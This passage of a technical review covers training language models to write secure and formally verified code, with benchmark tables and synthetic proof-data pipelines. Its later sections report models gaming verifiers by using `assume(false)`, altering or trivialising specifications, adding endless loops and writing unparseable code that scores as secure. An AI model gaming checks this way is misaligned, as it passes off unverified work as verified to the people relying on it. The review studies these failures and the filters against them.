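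Without the second term in the formula, StarCoder2-7B's warnings fell further, to 8.0%, but its success on ordinary problems also fell, to 27.4%. Hasan and colleagues explain that the model had learned to write incoherent code, or code that could not be parsed, which an analyser can wrongly classify as secure. Extending the data correction to three rounds cut the flagged share to 9.4%, but it produced overcomplicated programs, and the model trained on them did worse.

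### Rewarding individual tokens

Reinforcement learning scores programs that the model writes itself. With one score for a whole program, it is hard to tell which line earned it. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents SRCode, a training method that rewards individual tokens.

The PrimeVul+ dataset has 2,500 tasks of three kinds: finding flaws, fixing them, and writing secure code. It was built from 3,289 samples from PrimeVul, whose "vulnerable" labels did best in most of the audits described above. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, repaired the flawed code, and the repairs were screened with CodeQL and manual spot checks. The model being trained first learns from worked examples of finding and fixing flaws, then practises writing code with reinforcement learning.

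During this practice, a teacher model reads each program and marks the tokens that implement a security measure. The reward for one token is

r = r₀ + α (if the teacher marked the token) − c/L (if the teacher found a vulnerability anywhere)

where r₀ is an ordinary quality reward, α is a fixed bonus, c depends on how many flaws the teacher found and how serious they were, and L is the program's length in tokens. The bonus goes to particular tokens, but the penalty is spread evenly over the whole program, so it does not show which line was at fault. Everything depends on the teacher's judgement, as Quan and colleagues acknowledge.

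The share of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's programs that both worked and were secure rose from 28.9% to 38.5% on the C and C++ tasks in CWEval, and from 45.0% to 54.2% on the Python tasks. Performance on general programming benchmarks held steady or improved. Nearly every C and C++ score in the paper is a multiple of 1/52, which suggests a test of 52 tasks. If so, the gain was from 15 tasks to 20.

The token rewards appear to account for much of the improvement. The model scored 32.7% on the C and C++ tasks when trained only on worked examples. Adding reinforcement learning without token rewards lowered the score to 30.8%.

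### Scores from analysers and scores from tests

Most of these projects used static analysers both to choose the training data and to grade the results. A model can then score better by learning what the analyser looks for. Tests that run the program can check for this, and the table compares the two kinds of grading for the same trained models.

| Training method | Model | No analyser warning, before → after | Works and passes security tests, before → after |
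|---|---|---|---|
| SafeCoder | CodeLlama-7B | 47.6% → 60.6% | 8.9% → 7.1% |
| SafeCoder | Mistral-7B | 51.5% → 60.4% | 12.5% → 11.5% |
| Secure-Instruct, 15,600 snippets | CodeLlama-7B | 47.6% → 69.8% | 8.9% → 22.9% |
| Secure-Instruct, 15,600 snippets | Mistral-7B | 51.5% → 66.4% | 12.5% → 18.3% |
| SafeCoder | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 75.9% → 87.2% | 28.9% → 19.2% |
| DiSCo | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 75.9% → 80.0% | 28.9% → 23.1% |
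| SRCode | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 75.9% → 88.7% | 28.9% → 38.5% |

(The first four rows come from Li and colleagues and the last three from Quan and colleagues, whose test scores here cover only C and C++. The two teams used different analyser benchmarks.)

Analyser scores rose in every row, but test scores fell in four of the seven. SafeCoder's decline is well established, since Li and colleagues note that CWEval also reported it. A general loss of programming skill doesn't explain it, because SafeCoder raised CodeLlama-7B's success rate on ordinary problems from 25.5% to 32.0%. The DiSCo result is less clear, because DiSCo contains only Python, which makes C and C++ a harsh test, and the team that ran the test was promoting a rival method. Secure-Instruct and SRCode improved on both measures, but the evidence for each comes from the team that built it.

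"No warnings" is a weak specification of secure code, because a program can meet it by avoiding a risky library call that the task requires. Hasan and colleagues name this as a danger of this kind of training. They report that their trained StarCoder2-7B drew warnings on 11.4% of its programs, compared with 53.2% for GPT-4o and 46.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they did not check whether the programs in that comparison worked. The trained model solved 38.9% of ordinary programming problems, while Claude solved 92.3%.

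Li and colleagues defend using CodeQL to check whether code is secure. They examined 291 snippets that it had passed and found all of them secure. That is hard to reconcile with the flaws CodeQL missed in Firouzi and Ghafari's trial. One possible reason for the difference is that many of the benchmark's scenarios were adapted from CodeQL's own examples, which are the cases it was built to catch.

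Kadam's comparison is the broadest and the least favourable to training. It compares each method with best-of-n, in which the original model writes several programs and the one ranked highest by a formula is kept. With the same number of model calls, fine-tuning clearly beat best-of-n only on the number of analyser warnings. In a separate test of 66 published techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B, only one clearly beat best-of-n on its own main goal, which is about as many as chance would produce. Those 66 include methods for making code faster or more readable as well as more secure. However, best-of-n needs the extra model calls every time it is used, while a team trains the model only once.

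### Flaws that depend on a policy

Hasan and colleagues tested whether their training carried over to unfamiliar weaknesses. They removed from the DiSCo training data every weakness type that appears in two benchmarks, then trained StarCoder2-7B again. The warning rate on one benchmark fell from 56.3% to 16.6%, compared with 11.4% when those types were included. The model had clearly learned something that applied beyond the weakness types in its training data, at least for the kinds of pattern that analysers detect.

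Many flaws have no such pattern. Wu and colleagues grouped their tasks by what a defence would need to do. For tasks where the danger was a memory error, an average of 34.3% of the six agents' attempts both worked and were secure. The figure was 18.3% for access control and 0.7% for information exposure, where a program reveals data it should withhold. It was 2.4% for server-side request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a server into contacting an address it shouldn't. The rates for information exposure and request forgery remained among the lowest when the agents were reminded about security.

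As with the missing permission checks, avoiding these flaws requires knowing what the people who run the service want to allow. Ten thousand examples of secure code might teach a model to ask about this, but they can't contain the answer for a new program. The agents in these tests had nobody to ask, and their descriptions didn't state the policy. An attempt could therefore fail because it lacked a specification, no matter how much secure code the model had seen.

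### Recognising a flaw and avoiding it

*TOSSS* (Damie, Makhanu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise secure code without having to write any. The researchers showed 14 models two versions of a function, from before and after a security fix, and asked which the model preferred. Each model judged 500 pairs in C or C++ and 500 in Java. Guessing would score 0.5.

When the prompt did not mention security, scores on C and C++ ranged from 0.480 for Mistral Large to 0.878 for GLM-5, with GPT-5.4 at 0.866 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.864. Asking for the more secure version raised the average by only 0.021, and it lowered the score of Codestral, a model specialised for code, from 0.680 to 0.608. By contrast, a reminder had a large effect on the agents in Wu and colleagues' tests. A reminder may matter less here because the model is shown both versions and can pick out the extra check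 unprompted, whereas a model writing from scratch has to produce the check itself.

The task is easier than judging real code, because one of the two versions is supposed to be flawed and the other repaired. In Damie and colleagues' example, the repaired version adds a test for a missing value. A model that always chose the version with more checks might do well. The pairs come from public fixes, so they include labelling errors, and some may have been in the models' training data.

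Sun and colleagues asked agents to review their own code after an exploit had shown it to be vulnerable. The agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked why they had written the code that way, in 76.5% of cases they attributed it to similar code elsewhere in the project. This explanation fits the experiment, in which changing the similar code changed the result, though agents' accounts of their own choices may be unreliable.

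If models can recognise the flaws they write, a separate review might provide some of the gain that teams seek from training. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that a different model could help with that review, because the six agents succeeded on different tasks. At least one agent wrote working, secure code in 44.0% of tasks, while the best single agent did so in 25.1%.

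## How little verified code exists and what a training record must hold

Verified code avoids much of the labelling problem, because anyone who doubts that a program meets its specification can rerun the verifier. But very little of it exists. For *DafnyBench*, Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues (2024) gathered all the public Dafny files on GitHub up to the end of 2023, about 15,000 of them. Removing near-duplicates left about 5,000. Removing files that Dafny could not verify and those from an existing benchmark, Clover, left 1,112. Of these, 374 had no postcondition and 459 had no loop invariants or assertions. Dropping both groups left 556.

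DafnyBench also includes 62 textbook programs from Clover and 164 translations of Python exercises, bringing the total to 782 programs and about 53,000 lines. Roughly a quarter verify without any hints, so they offer little practice in writing proofs. By contrast, *Formal Disco* notes that GitHub has millions of Python repositories. Xia and Alalfi's small fine-tuning experiment used more than 100,000 Python functions.

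Verus, a verifier for Rust, had even less verified code. *Automated Proof Generation for Rust Code via Self-Evolution* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2024) counted fewer than 500 Verus-verified files on GitHub. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) extracted 849 proof tasks from eight open-source systems, including an operating system, a storage system and a controller for Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes these as almost all the open-source systems verified with Verus and puts their total at under 200,000 lines. It says Verus code is unlikely to exceed one million lines in the next couple of years.

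That forecast may be too low if coding agents write much of the new code. *SeVerus* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) measured 230,300 lines in six Verus projects, five of which were in Yang and colleagues' collection. The sixth, TLA-RS, has 94,600 lines and more than half of all the proof functions, and its main contributor is the coding agent Claude Code.

Older proof languages have larger collections. Chakraborty, Ebner and colleagues assembled 600,000 lines of F*, a language that combines programs and proofs, for *Towards Neural Synthesis for SMT-Assisted Proof-Oriented Programming* (2024), and later extended the set to 940,000. The set includes cryptographic code used in Linux, Firefox and Python. The proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, had 200,000 lines of Isabelle when its developers first completed it in 2009 (Trustworthy Systems, *Proof Statistics*), and more than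 a million by 2022 (Andronick, *The seL4 Verification Journey*). *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) reports 50,000 lines of Coq for the compiler CompCert, about half the figure that Brun and colleagues cite.

| Collection | Language | Lines | What they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Dafny | 53,000 | 782 short programs |
| The six SeVerus projects | Rust with Verus | 230,300 | 2,693 proof functions and the code around them |
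| F* dataset, extended | F* | 940,000 | about 54,000 definitions |
| seL4 | Isabelle | over 1,000,000 | one kernel |
| CompCert | Rocq (Coq) | about 100,000 | one compiler |

These come to about 2.3 million lines in five languages. *Formal Disco* notes that agents have written single codebases of up to hundreds of thousands of lines, so perhaps a dozen unverified projects of that size would equal the table's total line count.

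The line counts also overstate how rich the collections are. In the first version of the F* dataset, 27% of the 32,054 definitions have only a simple type as their specification. Such a type might require a function to take a natural number and return another, and a function that always returns 42 would satisfy it. Only 19% are proofs of a stated theorem. The million lines for seL4 are mostly much stricter, but they all concern the same kernel.

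### Cost, experts and changing tools

The seL4 team verified 7,500 lines of C with those first 200,000 lines of proof, about 27 lines of proof per line of code. Trustworthy Systems puts the whole project at about 25 person-years, and *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes about 20 of them to the proof. Much of that time went into new research and tools, and the group thought it could repeat the work in under ten person-years.

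Other projects have needed much less proof. Chakraborty and colleagues cite reports of three to five lines of proof per line of verified F* code. *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* (2023) covers ten algorithms and data structures, for which specification and verification took on average 1.14 times as much text as implementation and testing. The amount of proof needed evidently depends on the program and on what its developers want to prove. A sorting routine has a short specification, while the seL4 proof connects an abstract description of a kernel to its C code through several layers.

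Few programmers can do this work, because the tools are hard to learn. Loughridge and colleagues say that verifying code can easily take more than ten times as much human effort as writing it. Chen and colleagues report that even experts needed many months to write a couple of thousand lines of Verus proof. Verus was also only about three years old at the time of their paper, whereas the Lean and F* collections had taken more than a decade to build.

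Some verified code later stops verifying. Silva and colleagues could not get two of the eight systems in VeruSAGE-Bench to verify with any version of Verus they could build. In the F* dataset, every project uses the same version of the language and solver, but only 90% of the definitions could be rechecked on their own. One reason is that small changes can alter an SMT solver's search. The text of a proof that no longer checks can still be used for training, but no one can confirm the proof without recovering the setup in which it worked.

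Changes to the program can break a proof too. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) described the seL4 proof as the only one of its scale that developers had kept current through almost a decade of changes to requirements, design and code. A company that wants verified software has to pay to maintain the proof as well as to write it.

### Shortages of programs, specifications and proofs

Chen and colleagues faced three shortages when they built SAFE, a system that trains models to write Verus proofs. The first was a shortage of suitable programs. Verus supported only part of Rust, with little or no support for `for` loops, iterators and hash maps. Large projects usually needed restructuring before anyone could verify them, and very small programs, such as one that prints "hello world", often had nothing worth proving.

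The second shortage was specifications, which existed only in the few hundred files that people had already verified. The 45,395 ordinary Rust functions the team started with contained none. The third was proofs, and nobody can attempt a proof without both a supported program and a specification.

The compiler could check that a rewritten program used only supported features, and the verifier could check its proof, but neither could measure the quality of a specification, so Chen and colleagues estimated it from test cases. They deliberately kept incomplete specifications because complete ones would have been too hard for an early model to prove. That makes sense for teaching a model to write proofs, but a model trained on the same set to write specifications could learn to write incomplete ones.

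### Small programs and real systems

`CopyArray` is typical of the small programs in early benchmarks. It has one loop, a few lines of specification and a proof made of loop invariants. Yang and colleagues compared the 150 tasks in VerusBench, which represent such programs, with tasks from real systems.

| Average per task | VerusBench | VeruSAGE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Total lines | 52 | 954 |
| Lines of specification | 8 | 498 |
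| Lines of proof | 11 | 54 |
| Lines of loop invariants | 7 | 1 |
| Loops | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| Helper lemmas | 0.07 | 2.6 |

*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* quotes an earlier comparison of 947 lines against 32, with about 50 times the specification and 5 times the proof. In both versions, the specification grows much faster than the proof. A model working on a real system must read hundreds of lines about the system's state before it can write the few dozen lines that the verifier needs. Those lines are also of a different kind, because experts rarely need a loop invariant and instead split a hard proof into helper lemmas, which are smaller theorems that they prove separately.

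A few systems account for most of the average length. Tasks from the Kubernetes controller average 4,016 lines, and those from a library for reading and writing binary data average 99. Without the three largest groups of tasks, the remaining half average about 257 lines, still five times the VerusBench figure. The files also overlap heavily, because each includes every definition its target depends on. Together they contain about 810,000 lines, although the systems they come from have fewer than 200,000.

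*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* also counted how many of 20 features from the Verus tutorial each collection uses. Real systems used 16. In two early synthetic datasets, only four features (SAFE) and five (AlphaVerus) appeared in more than 0.5% of programs. Loop invariants appeared in 45.9% of SAFE's programs and 78.5% of AlphaVerus's, but in fewer than 10% of the real tasks. Yang and colleagues found Verus's special solver for reasoning about individual bits in 17% of VeruSAGE-Bench tasks and in none of the three small-program benchmarks they examined. Operating systems often pack several permissions into the bits of one number, so a model trained without examples of that solver lacks a tool it will probably need.

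Adding more programs of the same kind would not fill these gaps. *Formal Disco* therefore measures a dataset's variety by its entropy. For a feature such as "uses a lemma", let P(v) be the share of programs with value v, here yes or no. The entropy is

H = −Σ P(v) log₂ P(v)

A feature's entropy is 0 if all or none of the programs use it, and 1 if half of them do. SAFE contains no lemmas, so its entropy for lemmas is 0. A dataset made of a trillion copies of one program would have an entropy of 0 for every feature.

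A dataset can have high entropy without resembling real software. For loop invariants, SAFE's synthetic exercises score higher than the real systems, because SAFE's 45.9% share gives an entropy of about 0.995, almost the maximum, while a share below 10% gives less than 0.47. The measure helps find features that a dataset lacks, but someone still has to decide how common each feature should be.

### What a useful record would contain

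Even a varied collection of finished programs omits most of what the programmers had to work out. For the version of `CopyArray` that must clear leftover cells to avoid leaking old data, a full training record could look like this.

| Part of the record | Example | What a model could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Intent in plain language | "Put this message in the buffer. Nothing from an earlier message may go out with it." | What people ask for and what they leave unsaid |
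| Specification | The original postcondition, plus a requirement that leftover cells are zero | How to turn the request into logic |
| Code | The copying loop and a second loop that clears the rest | How to meet the specification |
| Proof | Invariants for both loops | How to convince the verifier |
| Failed attempts | The same program without one invariant, with Dafny's error message | How to repair a proof |
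| Wrong programs | A version that copies correctly but keeps the old cells | How to recognise a weak specification |
| Dependencies | The type of the buffer and the function that sends it | Which facts and callers matter |
| History | A later change that lets the buffer hold several messages | How to update the code, specification and proof together |

Existing datasets best cover the middle rows. DafnyBench, VeruSAGE-Bench and the F* dataset contain specifications, code and proofs that a verifier has accepted. seL4 also has records of individual proof steps. The FVELER dataset has 29,125 seL4 theorems, and *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) extracted 181,887 pairs of proof states and next steps from FVELER's training portion.

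Zhang and colleagues added a plain-language explanation to about 200,000 such steps. Each record gives the lemma, the command, the goals that remained before and after it, and a model's explanation of why the command helped. Isabelle checked the commands, but nothing comparable checked the explanations. Verus doesn't produce such a sequence of states because its solver tries to prove a function as a whole, so a record for Verus has to show how entire attempts changed.

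A single finished proof can also show too little of how a theorem can be proved. When Silva and colleagues hid the lemmas behind a theorem and asked GPT-6 Sol to prove it again, its successful proofs restated only 11% of the hidden lemmas. Training that rewarded only the original proof would have marked most of these valid proofs wrong.

Failed attempts rarely appear in repositories, since programmers normally publish the version that works. Chen and colleagues kept their model's failures, and each of their debugging examples contains an incorrect proof, Verus's error message and a later correct proof. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* keeps the longer logs of coding agents, including their reasoning between attempts. Both datasets include only failures that were followed by a correct proof, so they have no examples of a model discovering that a proof is impossible because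 the code or the specification is wrong.

Wrong programs are even scarcer. As a substitute, Chen and colleagues replaced the correct results of tests with random ones, and kept a specification if it rejected at least 60% of them. But random outputs are easy to reject. If the target of `CopyArray` were filled with random values, the copied cells would almost certainly be wrong, and the original postcondition would reject the result. That postcondition would score close to 100% while still permitting the leak. Mistakes that programmers really made are better examples. The seL4 team found 144 bugs in its C code during verification, after testing and student projects had found 16. Each of the 144 would be a useful record if paired with its correction and the part of the specification it violated. *FVEL* (2024), which introduced FVELER, instead describes extracting lemmas, proof states and the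 links between theories from the finished proof.

Those links show what a proof depends on, and the F* dataset records them too, along with the compiler settings for each definition. Yang and colleagues wanted to test proof writing alone, so VeruSAGE-Bench puts everything a task needs into one file and a model never has to search for it. In a real project, finding the right lemmas can be a large part of the work. Silva and colleagues describe a function that checks whether a list is in order and contains no value more than twice. Its proof uses 17 helper lemmas, and one theorem about the Kubernetes controllers depends on 655.

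Most datasets are snapshots that don't record how the code, specification and proof changed together. The F* dataset stores the exact version of each project, so a researcher could go back through earlier versions. The long-maintained seL4 repository is probably the best source of these coordinated changes. However, a proof repair may take many commits, and somebody would have to work out which requirement prompted it.

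The link from intent to specification is the hardest part of a training record to find. Some DafnyBench files lack suitable comments, and the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can turn a request into a specification. *SkillForge* (2026) adds plain-language descriptions to existing Dafny programs, including 86 from DafnyBench. One reads "Return true if x is even." These descriptions were written after the programs, so they explain what a program does, which may differ from what somebody originally wanted.

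Other datasets start with a human request and add the specification later. *A benchmark for vericoding* uses programming exercises from APPS and HumanEval, but a language model wrote their Dafny specifications. Chen and colleagues likewise had GPT-4o write the first specifications from each function's code and comments. A model trained on such pairs learns another model's interpretation of the request, including any mistakes the filters missed.

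The closest thing to a human-made pair is a Dafny file whose author wrote both the comment and the specification. But that author already knew how to express the requirement in logic, and the file doesn't show which alternatives they considered. A comment such as "copies the source into the target" fits both contradictory rules for the leftover cells. To teach a model how to choose between them, the record would need to include the question "What should happen to the rest of the buffer?" and an answer from someone who knew what the buffer was for.

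## Producing verified training programs with a proof checker

A verifier can check any number of proofs without a human reader, so several teams have used one to help produce verified code that people have not written. Most of them follow the same loop. A language model writes a program, a formal specification and a proof, and the verifier accepts or rejects the result. The team trains the model on the accepted results and on successful repairs of rejected proofs, then repeats the loop with a model that succeeds more often.

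The loop needs some successes to start, and a model trained on little code in the language produces few. To start SAFE, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-4o nonstop for a month, using a long prompt of expert advice to write Verus proofs, and got more than a thousand verified functions. They then switched to a smaller open model, DeepSeekCoder, which at first proved 9% of 139 human-written test tasks with one attempt at each. That rose to 32% after one round of training, 42% after two and 43% after three, when the team stopped. GPT-4o proved 26%, even with the long prompt.

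Learning from failed proofs also helped. The final model solved 59.7% of the tasks when it made 100 fresh attempts at each, and 70.5% when it wrote ten proofs for each task and tried ten repairs of each proof.

The pipelines differ mainly in where their programs come from. *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) translates verified Dafny programs into Verus. *ATLAS* (Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) turns Python solutions to programming problems into Dafny. In both *Formal Disco* and VeruSyn, the pipeline presented in *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*, models write new programs.

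| Pipeline | Starting material | Language | Verified programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaVerus | 562 Dafny programs | Verus | 247 |
| SAFE | 21,398 small Rust programs | Verus | 9,706 |
| ATLAS | About 12,800 Python problems | Dafny | 2,751 |
| VeruSyn | SAFE's data and about 1,000 tutorial examples | Verus | 6.9 million |
| Formal Disco | 100,000 project descriptions and language manuals | Dafny, Verus, Frama-C | Over 100,000 |

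### Starting from existing programs

SAFE started with the 21,398 functions, out of 45,395 collected, that GPT-4o could rewrite in the part of Rust that Verus supports. Models then wrote 19,017 specifications that passed a quality filter, and the proof rounds produced the 9,706 verified programs and 10,486 debugging examples.

Aggarwal and colleagues started with the DafnyBench programs that need proof annotations. An open model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote up to 256 Verus translations of each. If none verified, a search program tried to repair the most promising ones, which it ranked by

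score = (verified functions − α × errors − β × warnings) / all functions

where α and β set the penalties. A translation with three functions, two of them verified, and one error scores (2 − α)/3. The search spends more of its attempts on high-scoring translations, and each time it gives the model the verifier's error messages.

This team put randomly chosen successes into the model's later prompts as examples and did no training. Other models could use the same examples. On 85 functions from a Verus version of the HumanEval benchmark, with 256 attempts at each, the examples raised the share GPT-4o solved from 27.1% to 37.7%. Llama's share rose from 11.8% to 27.1% with the examples, and to 32.9% with both the examples and the repair search.

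ATLAS fixes the specification before anyone writes the code. Its starting problems come from programming contests, and each has a Python solution and tests. A model first writes a Dafny specification. Bakšys and colleagues noticed that repeated error correction tends to weaken postconditions, so the pipeline then freezes the specification. When a model later writes the code and proof, it must leave the preconditions exactly as they were and may add postconditions but not remove any. The success rate was 47% on problems rated easy and about 20% on the hardest. (The counts behind these rates add up to 4,417 successes, more than the 2,751 finished programs, so they may include programs that a later check rejected.)

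Each finished program provided about seven training examples, 19,385 in all. The tasks include writing a specification from a description, writing code from a specification, and filling in missing proof annotations. More than a third of the examples are repairs of failed attempts.

Training on these examples raised Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, a small open model, from 32.4% to 56.9% on DafnyBench, with ten attempts allowed per program. Both figures include the 26.9% of programs that Dafny can verify without annotations. Of the programs that do need annotations, the model went from solving about 8% to about 41%. On DafnySynthesis, where a model writes a whole verified program from a description, it rose from 15.8% to 65.8% with five attempts per program. That benchmark accepts any program that verifies and has a non-trivial specification, so some of the accepted programs may have weak specifications.

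### Generating programs from scratch

A pipeline that translates programs can't produce more of them than it starts with. VeruSyn avoids this limit by having a model write new programs. It first fine-tuned the model on SAFE's data, using prompts that give instructions and then a Rust program to prove. It then gave the model only the same instructions, without a program. The model completed the prompt by inventing a Rust program, then repeated that program with a proof.

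A model working this way soon repeats itself, so after every 500 outputs VeruSyn compares the new programs with all the earlier ones, using a method that detects near-identical text. It stops generating programs when at least 95% of the latest 500 are duplicates. The first model wrote 6.4 million programs before it reached that point. A second model, trained on the first one's verified output, wrote 29 million.

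The share of distinct programs that verified also rose, from about 24% in the first round to 84% in the second. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* counts this as an improvement in the generator. The second model may instead have written programs that were easier to prove, and the counts alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

To cover more of the language, Verus experts wrote close to 1,000 short programs, each showing one feature from the Verus tutorial. The models wrote 2,000 variations on each in the first round and 4,000 in the second. Both methods together produced 43.2 million programs, of which 14.7 million were distinct and 7.7 million verified. An incompatible new release of Verus cut the verified total to 6.9 million. Each of the 20 tutorial features the team tracked appears at least 8,600 times, although eight of them occur in fewer than 0.5%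 of programs.

The third ingredient is 4,557 records of a coding agent at work, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from 2025. Most of the records came from programs in the large synthetic set, with their proofs removed. The other 1,386 came from 289 VeruSAGE-Bench tasks, drawn from three real systems. The team left all the tasks from those three systems out of its tests, which left 560 tasks from six other systems.

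On real systems, training on these few thousand records helped more than training on the 6.9 million programs. Within 100 attempts, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B solved 15% of the 560 tasks after training only on the programs, 35% after training only on the agent records, and 39% after both. Combining the agent records with 0.5% of the large set, about 35,000 programs, gave nearly the same result as using all of it. When a weaker model, o4-mini, produced the records instead of Sonnet, the score fell from 39% to 15%. Producing good records therefore took a strong model to write them as well as a verifier to select them. On the small programs in VerusBench, the large set helped more, with 79% solved after training on it alone and 47% after training on the agent records alone.

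### Competing with a larger model

The VeruSyn team compared its trained model with Sonnet 4.5, allowing each up to 600 outputs per task. Each model first made 100 attempts at a task. If all of them failed, it made five rounds of 100 repairs, ten for each of the ten most promising failures.

| Outputs per task | VerusBench, VeruSyn | VerusBench, Sonnet 4.5 | VeruSAGE-Bench, VeruSyn | VeruSAGE-Bench, Sonnet 4.5 |
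|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 46% | 7% | 26% |
| 10 | 42% | 64% | 25% | 39% |
| 100 | 75% | 72% | 39% | 46% |
| Up to 600, with repairs | 83% | 76% | 49% | 54% |

With the full budget, the small model did better on short programs and slightly worse on real systems. It cost $0.61 per VeruSAGE-Bench task, compared with $39.24 for Sonnet. With only one attempt, it was far behind on both benchmarks. Making many attempts is reasonable because the verifier identifies the correct proof, so nobody has to read the failures.

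The small model saves less when the two models are compared at the same success rate. Sonnet solved 39% of the system tasks in ten attempts, and the small model needed 100 to match it. A hundred attempts cost $8.04 with Sonnet and $0.17 with the small model, a difference of about fifty times. If cost is proportional to the number of attempts, Sonnet's ten cost about $0.80, or about five times as much as the small model's hundred. The comparison also leaves out the cost of making the training data, and neither model worked as an agent, which is how Sonnet writes its best proofs.

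### Formal Disco and the search for variety

VeruSyn handles repetition by discarding duplicates, while *Formal Disco* tries to make its models write more varied programs. It divides the work among three kinds of worker that share a list of tasks. Each kind is a language model with its own instructions.

The initiator receives a README, the file that describes a software project, chosen at random from 100,000 on GitHub, along with up to two short extracts from the language's manual. The README serves only as inspiration, since most projects are far too large to verify. The initiator writes a small program on a related theme, with a specification and a proof. If the program fails to verify, a fixer reads the error messages and proposes a change, stopping after three tries. If the program verifies, an extender adds to it, for example with a new function or a lemma. The extended program then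 goes back to a fixer or on to another extender.

Claude models ran the first batch, successfully starting a program 23% of the time in Dafny and 11% in Verus. Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B then learned from their successes and ran the later batches. After five rounds, it matched or beat the Claude models at all three tasks in both languages.

If the only goal were to pass the verifier, a model could get there by writing ever simpler programs. The system therefore trains only on successful examples whose programs are unusual. It starts from the entropy measure described earlier and works out how much each program adds to it. If P(v) is the share of programs that have value v for some feature, a program with that value has a surprisal of

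S = −log₂ P(v)

and the entropy of the dataset is the average surprisal of its programs. If half of all programs contain a lemma, every program has a surprisal of 1 bit, so the entropy is 1 bit. If only 1% contain a lemma, each of those has a surprisal of 6.6 bits and each of the others about 0.014, and the average is 0.08 bits.

The system ranks programs by surprisal on four features: the number of annotations in a function, the size of its lemmas, the arrangement of its loops, and the length of its code. Each program keeps its best rank of the four, so a program that is unusual in only one respect can still rank high. The next model trains on the top third. Over the rounds, entropy generally rose on all four features. By the last round, it was higher than in the Claude programs on every feature except lemma size in Verus. In Dafny, the typical length of a program's longest function grew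 from 13 lines to 21.

The variety of the programs also depended on the READMEs and manual extracts. Without READMEs, Claude Opus 4.5 kept writing textbook exercises such as stacks and search trees. In samples of 128, the names in its programs used 151 different words, compared with 555 when it had READMEs. Its success rate also fell, from 23.0% to 12.8%. Without the manual extracts, four of 30 Dafny features never appeared. Dividing the work mainly affected program length. Programs by a single agent averaged 85 lines and never exceeded 128, while the three workers' programs averaged 268 lines and the longest had over 3,000.

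Training on the finished datasets made Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B better at adding annotations to human-written programs. On the DafnyBench programs that need annotations, its success rate within 16 attempts rose from 19.5% to 40.4%. ATLAS achieved about the same rate with a much smaller model and far fewer programs, though the two teams used different prompts and numbers of attempts. On VerusBench, Qwen's first-attempt score rose from 8.7% to 43.0%, the same as Claude Opus 4.5's. In a harder test, the model had to write missing proofs for 357 Dafny lemmas. Its first-attempt score rose from 4.5% to 25.5%, while Opus scored 61.6%.

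Training the same Qwen model on SAFE's programs gives some evidence that variety helps, though the two datasets also differ in other ways. The SAFE-trained model's first-attempt score on VerusBench was 40.9%, nearly as good as that of the model trained on Formal Disco's programs. With more attempts, the SAFE-trained model levelled off at 51%, while the other reached 59.1%. The paper's ablations, which remove one part of the system at a time, cover the workers, the READMEs and the manual extracts but not the entropy ranking, so it's unclear how much the ranking contributed.

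### What the verifier lets through

All of these pipelines keep a program if its code agrees with its specification, so an empty `CopyArray` whose postcondition covers only the length would pass. Chen and colleagues describe a binary search whose only postcondition is that the answer isn't negative. Verus can prove that without any annotations, so a model learns nothing about writing proofs from the example.

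SAFE tries to catch such specifications by checking them against randomly altered test results. It also requires a specification to accept at least 80% of the unaltered results. To see whether this filtering mattered, the team repeated the last round of training with specifications chosen at random from everything its models had written. First-attempt accuracy fell from 43.2% to 30.2%, or 18 fewer tasks out of 139. Sixteen of the 18 came from one group of 38 tasks, so the loss was large but mostly confined to that group.

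ATLAS also has Dafny check test results against the specification. For a function that recognises palindromes, the specification must allow the answer "true" for "aba" and should rule out "false". Without these checks, the pipeline produced a function for recognising arithmetic progressions that had no postcondition. The checks raised the trained model's DafnySynthesis score from 58.4% to 65.8%, but made almost no difference on DafnyBench, which supplies the specifications.

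AlphaVerus has a human-written Dafny original for every translation, so one model compares the two. Another model looks for a trivial program that satisfies the new specification, such as one that returns an empty array. If it finds one, the pipeline discards the translation. A text search also removes programs that use `assume(false)`, a debugging statement that makes Verus accept anything after it.

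Aggarwal and colleagues switched off all three checks and ran the loop on 100 programs. At first only one translation used `assume(false)`, but it became an example in later prompts, and soon the model was using the statement everywhere. When the team blocked it, the model used other tricks, including trivial specifications and a rare setting that permits infinite loops. The model itself had not been changed, so the cheat spread only through the examples in its prompts.

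VeruSyn's models cheated too. The most common trick was to change the specification. In `CopyArray`, that could mean turning the postcondition into a precondition, so that a program may call the function only when the target already holds the copy. The verifier would then accept any function body. Other models assumed the statement they had to prove, or added an endless loop before the end of the function, because a function that never returns can't violate its postcondition. VeruSyn now rejects proofs that alter the specification or add assumptions, and newer versions of Verus require a proof that every loop ends. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* warns that without such filters a model would cheat more with each round of training.

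These filters stop a model from changing a specification, but a specification can be trivial from the start. VeruSyn's tutorial prompt requests at least 20 lines and no "overly simplistic logic", but it doesn't enforce either requirement. In Formal Disco, a worker succeeds if its program compiles and verifies. Neither system has an original program or a set of tests to compare a specification with, because a model invented both the program and its purpose. The two largest collections therefore have the least protection against weak specifications. Their benchmark results don't reveal the problem, because the benchmarks supply the specification and the model writes only the proof.

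### Rewarding the verifier's verdict

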